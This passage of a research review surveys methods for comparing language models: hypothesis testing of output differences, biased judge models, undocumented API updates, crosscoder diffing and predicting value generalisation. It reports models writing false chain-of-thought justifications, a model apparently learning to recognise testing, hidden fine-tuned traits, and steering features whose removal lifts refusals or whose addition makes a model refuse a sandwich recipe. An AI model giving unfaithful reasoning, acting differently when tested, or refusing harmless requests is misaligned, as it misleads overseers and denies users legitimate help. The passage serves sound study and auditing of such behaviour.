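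They also checked answers from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published Model Spec. The judges considered all five answers problematic on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and on 5.1% of requests where OpenAI's models strongly disagreed. Some of these requests exposed conflicts within the spec, for example between assuming that users mean well and withholding risky information. On others, the spec's wording was open to interpretation. Asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one model stressed fairness and another from the same developer stressed the market.

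Directly asking models about their values may not reveal such differences. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compared ten models' answers to a standard questionnaire with their answers to concrete conflicts between values, and found that the models' priorities shifted broadly between the two.

### Generating and testing hypotheses

All of these studies start with some idea of what to look for, but Pope and colleagues' method is designed to find differences that nobody expected. Two models answer the same prompts, and a third model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes a hypothesis about how the two differ, such as "the first model gives more examples". A fourth model then reads answers to new prompts, without knowing which model wrote them, and scores how well each answer fits the hypothesis. The researchers keep a hypothesis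 only if these scores reliably separate the two models, and they adjust for the number of hypotheses tested.

The method revealed a strange side effect of changing ten facts stored in a Llama model, one of which involved Tirana, the capital of Albania. Afterwards, the model often drifted into writing about the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and it described entertainers as political figures. A test based on yes-or-no answers had shown almost no change.

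The method also found no differences in personality or values between a Llama model and a version trained to forget Harry Potter, which probably differ little in those respects. None of the 135 hypotheses about them passed the test. On prompts that ask a model to complete factual text, about 10 of 50 hypotheses passed, which suggests that the training had slightly damaged the model's factual writing.

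A hypothesis that passes can still be partly wrong, because many hypotheses combine several differences and a single correct one may be enough to tell the models apart. For each hypothesis, Kempf and colleagues therefore report how often the behaviour appears in either model's answers and how often it then identifies the right model. For the Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the hypothesis that it gave harmful advice was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of prompts.

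Some differences between models don't appear in their answers. Kempf and colleagues also tested a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is a woman. Neither of their methods detected this, because the assumption never appeared in the model's answers. Few of the prompts called for mentioning the user's gender.

### Judge models with habits of their own

Most of these methods use a language model as a judge to classify answers, and the judge's mistakes can create a false difference between models. Suppose two models both blame rent in 60% of their answers. If the judge misses 5% of these cases for the first model but 20% for the second, whose phrasing is less familiar, the measured rates will be 57% and 48%. A researcher can detect this by having people classify a sample of each model's answers and comparing the judge's error rates.

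Judges can also prefer their own writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions, and each ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that some apparent self-preference is just error on hard questions. It proposes checking whether a judge favours its own bad answers more than equally bad ones from another model.

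Style and labels seem to cause much of the self-preference in model judges. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged sets of story constraints chosen from a common list, which removed any trace of writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had chosen each set. Labelling a set as the judge's own raised its score, even when the label was false.

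Hiding the models' names is necessary, but a judge may still respond to a familiar style. A judge from an unrelated developer helps, although *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research in which judges also favoured models that behave like them.

This objection applies to Zhang and colleagues' results, since a Claude model both scored the answers and named the values each model expressed. To check answers against OpenAI's specification, they used three models from different developers as judges. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of answers, while OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged about 36%. The three agreed only moderately (0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement), often because they interpreted the rules differently.

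### Silent updates and hidden reasoning

A commercial model can change during a study. Kempf and colleagues compared the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview version and found changes that Google hadn't documented. Tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's. Researchers who record only the model's general name could mistake a change of version for a difference between developers.

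Researchers should record the exact version and date, and alternate requests between the models instead of testing one in March and the other in June. They can also send the same prompts at the start and end of the study to see whether either model has changed.

Formal tests for substituted models have limits. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that a test based on the maximum mean discrepancy did no better than chance when another model wrote 20% of the answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports detecting a 10% share with a few hundred requests. Its method also allows for the slight differences in answers that can arise when honest companies run the same model with different software and settings. But the method needs a local copy of the model for comparison, which outsiders don't have for GPT or Claude.

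Reasoning traces are even harder to compare, because many commercial developers hide them or show only a summary. A summary may omit the failed attempts and repeated checks that a researcher wants to count, and it may add habits of the model that wrote the summary. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, summarising final answers removed much of what identified the model that wrote them, and summarising traces could well have the same effect.

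Even a complete reasoning trace may leave out what determined the answer. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which models given a wrong hint wrote elaborate but false justifications for the answer the hint suggested. The paper's own method removes one step of a trace at a time and measures how much this changes the probability of each later step. A researcher could use it to test whether a model's written checks affect what follows, but only for models whose full traces and token probabilities are available.

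## How can models be compared by their internal representations?

Comparing models' answers reveals only the differences that the prompts bring out, which is why Kempf and colleagues missed one Gemma model's assumption about its user's gender. Researchers can instead look for such differences in the models' activations, which are the numbers a model computes for each token before it makes a prediction.

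Reading activations requires the model's parameters, so outsiders can study open models such as Llama and Qwen, but only the developers of GPT and Claude can study those models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) mentions that Anthropic used this kind of comparison to track how, during training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to show signs of recognising when it was being tested.

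### How a crosscoder works

At each layer, Qwen3-8B represents a token as a list of 4,096 numbers. Nobody can compare these with Llama's numbers one by one, because each model arranges them in its own way. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) proposed a solution in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a research note they describe as preliminary. A crosscoder describes both models' activations with a single list of features:

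1. Both models read the same text, and the researcher records their activations at one layer.
2. An encoder turns the two sets of activations for a token into one list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero.
3. A decoder rebuilds each model's activations from that list. Each feature has one direction in model A and another in model B, and the decoder adds up the directions in proportion to the strengths.

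If x and y are the activations of models A and B, and x̂ and ŷ are the rebuilt versions, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σ fⱼ(‖aⱼ‖ + ‖bⱼ‖),

where fⱼ is the strength of feature j, and aⱼ and bⱼ are its directions in the two models. The first two terms are the errors in rebuilding the activations. The last is a penalty for using features, which pushes the crosscoder to explain each token with only a few, and λ sets its size.

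The lengths of a feature's two directions indicate which model uses it. A common measure is

Rⱼ = ‖aⱼ‖ / (‖aⱼ‖ + ‖bⱼ‖).

A feature with the same length in both models has an R of 0.5 and counts as shared. If its length in model B is zero, R is 1, and the feature appears to exist only in model A.

### Why shared features can look exclusive

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model. Suppose a feature has strength 1 and a direction of length m would rebuild its part of a model's activations perfectly. The loss for a direction of length d is then (m − d)² + λd, which is lowest at d = m − λ/2, or at zero if m is below λ/2. With λ = 0.5, a feature with m = 2 in model A and m = 0.2 in model B gets lengths of 1.75 and 0, so its R is 1 even though model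 B also has the feature.

The crosscoder can also split one shared concept into two features, one for each model. The penalty doesn't discourage this, because fⱼ(‖aⱼ‖ + ‖bⱼ‖) is the same whether the two lengths belong to one feature or two.

Both errors occurred when Minder and colleagues compared Google's Gemma 2 2B base model with its chat version. The standard crosscoder marked 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but most of them also helped explain the base model's activations. The researchers then trained a crosscoder that has no length penalty and instead keeps only the strongest features, about 100 per token, so splitting a concept uses two of those places. Most of the features it marked as exclusive to the chat model were genuine, including features for harmful requests, false statements by the user and questions about the model's own feelings.

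To measure how much these features matter, the researchers added them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Adding the more exclusive half of the 3,176 features with the most extreme length ratios removed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions over the first nine tokens, while adding the other half removed 6%. Over whole answers, even adding the full list of features removed only 59% of the gap, so the crosscoder does not capture much of what chat training changed.

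### Reserving features for each model

Crosscoders can also miss features that only one model has. Training favours shared features because they reduce the total error more by helping to reconstruct both models' activations. When Jiralerspong and Bricken applied an ordinary crosscoder to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, they found no features that were fully exclusive to one model. Even the 500 features that leaned most towards Llama had an average R of 0.89, so their directions were still about an eighth as long in Qwen as in Llama.

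Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore designed the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder. In its main version, it reserves 5% of its 131,072 features for each model and leaves 90% shared. A feature reserved for Qwen has a length of exactly zero in Llama, so it can only help rebuild Qwen's activations. The researchers trained the crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations, half from web pages and half from chats. The two models divide text into tokens differently, so the researchers matched stretches of text to pair the activations. If one model read "1989" as one token and the other read "198" and "9", they paired the activations at the end of the number.

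In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, the new design found more of the concepts exclusive to one model than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it generally also produced more false positives. The same problem probably affects real models, because each model gets about 6,550 reserved features even if it has fewer concepts of its own. Llama and Qwen each had reserved features for hacking instructions, sexual content and medical misinformation, although the two models refuse such requests in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that most of the features their method marks as exclusive reflect no meaningful difference in behaviour, and they recommend the method only for finding candidates to investigate.

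### How the features got their names

Crosscoder features have no labels, so Claude 4.1 Opus read the ten texts on which each feature was strongest and described what they had in common. A judge model then tested the description by using it to tell those ten texts from ten random ones. A feature counted as interpretable if the judge sorted at least 80% of the texts correctly, and 5,129 of Qwen's reserved features and 4,133 of Llama's met this threshold.

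That was too many to examine by hand, so Claude flagged features that might involve harmful or otherwise concerning content, 251 for Qwen and 351 for Llama. This limits what the study can show about conceptual vocabulary, because a feature for military metaphors or for blaming high rents would probably not have been flagged.

The researchers tested promising features by steering (adding or subtracting a feature's direction in the model's activations as it writes). To check whether each feature was exclusive to one model, they trained a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate the feature's direction, and steered both models. Claude rated how similar the effects were from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating.

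### Party lines, American superiority and copyright

The table shows what happened when Jiralerspong and Bricken steered their main features. They found the last two in a second comparison, between OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B and a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

| Feature | Model | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party alignment | Qwen3-8B | Propaganda-like answers | Answers to questions it had refused |
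| American exceptionalism | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Claims of American superiority | No clear effect |
| Chinese Communist Party alignment | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Propaganda-like answers | Less censorship |
| Copyright refusal | GPT-OSS-20B | Refusals of harmless requests, such as a sandwich recipe | Attempts to write copyrighted text |

All four had the maximum exclusivity score of 5, but so did Llama features for descriptions of hiking trails and Qwen features for leap years. A high score means a feature's effect didn't carry over through the linear map. The other model may still have the concept but represent it differently.

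The evidence is strongest for the Qwen feature. Without steering, Qwen refused a question about Tiananmen Square, so the feature controls something the model already does. Across 30 questions on subjects such as Tibet and press freedom, adding the feature made the answers more favourable to the Chinese government and subtracting it made them less so, and the text stayed coherent either way. The researchers found the feature in all five dedicated crosscoders they trained on this pair of models, which varied in their random starts and numbers of reserved features. Narrower features about Taiwan or Hong Kong appeared in only two of the five.

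The researchers chose the name "Communist Party alignment". Claude had described the feature as covering terms related to human rights issues, dissent and persecution in China. In another run, the feature they counted as the same one covered authoritarian governments in general, and matching features across runs is also partly a matter of judgment. The feature may detect sensitive subjects, to which Qwen has learned to respond with a refusal or the official account.

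The Llama feature is weaker evidence that the models' ordinary answers differ. In the published example, Llama gave a balanced answer about the United States until the researchers added the feature. This shows that Llama has a direction that can produce nationalist claims, but not that it makes such claims more often than Qwen. The feature appeared in four of the five crosscoders.

The copyright feature is the best evidence that the method can find something unexpected. Earlier research had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect political features, but they hadn't known about this refusal mechanism. Subtracting the feature usually made GPT-OSS invent text instead of reproducing the real lyrics or passages, so the feature seems to control refusal rather than memory of the protected text.

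Many features found in only one model are harder to name than these. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that they tend to be active on more text than shared features and to mix several meanings.

### From a feature to its origin

Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claims about where the features they found came from. Qwen could have acquired its political feature from state media in its pretraining text, from refusals in its post-training data, or from both. DeepSeek built its model on Qwen3-8B, as the model's name indicates, so that model's feature could have come from Qwen's pretraining, from DeepSeek's answers, or from both. The DeepSeek result therefore doesn't settle where the feature came from, and it isn't independent confirmation from a second developer.

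Comparing a model with its earlier versions can narrow down the stage of training at which a feature emerged or changed. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses crosscoders on checkpoints saved during pretraining to track when features emerge. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues follow features through fine-tuning by taking a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model, fine-tuning its list of features, and examining how those features change.

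It is still difficult to determine when in training a feature appeared. Minder and colleagues point out that their crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active on different text. The dedicated version also had problems in early comparisons of base and fine-tuned models. Even reliably identifying the stage of training wouldn't show which data produced the feature.

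### The traces of narrow fine-tuning

When developers fine-tune a model on a single subject, simpler tools can reveal that subject. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) ran models on 10,000 ordinary web texts before and after fine-tuning. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences across texts at each of the first five tokens. The average differences often pointed to the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the texts were unrelated to it.

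One of the models had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, as in the experiments on subliminal learning. When the researchers converted the difference into tokens, "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" were among the most likely. When they added it to the activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about a "cozy cat coffee".

The researchers then gave this information to a GPT-5 agent and asked it to work out how each of 33 models, ranging from 1 to 32 billion parameters, had been fine-tuned. With five prompts to try on the models, the agent identified the general aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of them. An agent that could send 50 prompts but had no information about activations did so for 39%.

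The traces probably come from overfitting. If every training example concerns cake baking, a model can lower its training loss by always making cake-related text more likely. Removing the average difference from the activations made the three tested models worse at predicting the fine-tuning text, but two of them better at predicting ordinary web text. Mixing web text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces, and the agent mostly failed when the two were mixed in equal amounts.

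Ordinary chat training left few or no traces, so this method can't recover the many choices behind a commercial assistant. Its results are more useful as a warning to researchers, who often fine-tune a model on one narrow kind of example to learn how post-training works. The resulting change may be much easier to detect than any change a developer's varied data would produce.

### Predicting how a value will generalise

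Activations can also help predict what training will change. Training a model on one value can affect others. For example, according to earlier work, more empathetic models may be more likely to endorse conspiracy theories. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) cites this work and tests whether a developer could foresee such effects.

They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained separate copies of four Olmo 3 and Qwen3 base models on one value at a time, using preference tuning or supervised fine-tuning. Then they measured how each copy acted when two values conflicted. If a model's score for a value was a before training and a′ afterwards, the effect on that value was

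(a′ − a)/(1 − a) if the score rose, and (a′ − a)/a if it fell.

If training on kindness raised the score for honesty from 0.6 to 0.8, the effect would be 0.5, because training closed half of the remaining gap to 1. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 would give −0.5.

The researchers predicted these effects by computing a direction for each value. One method takes the average activations for answers that support the value and subtracts the average for answers that oppose it. If the directions for two values are similar, training on one should also strengthen the other. Across pairs of values, predictions from the best activation-based methods had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. Predictions from comparing written descriptions of the values had a correlation of 0.05.

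Even an ideal measure of similarity would reach a correlation of only about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on kindness may affect honesty more than training on honesty affects kindness. Still, a correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the rankings. A developer could use the measure to decide which side effects to test first, but it can't replace the tests.

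Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on 64 sets of six values. They inserted a response that violated the values into a conversation and checked whether the model returned to them. Models trained on values with more similar directions returned to them more often (correlation of 0.43). This may mean coherent principles are more robust, but six similar values also give a model more practice at one kind of behaviour.

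The similarities between values were much the same in all the models, with an average correlation of 0.84. Olmo and Qwen therefore seem to relate values to one another in similar ways, even though different organisations trained them. They could still differ in how strongly they follow each value, which this comparison doesn't measure.
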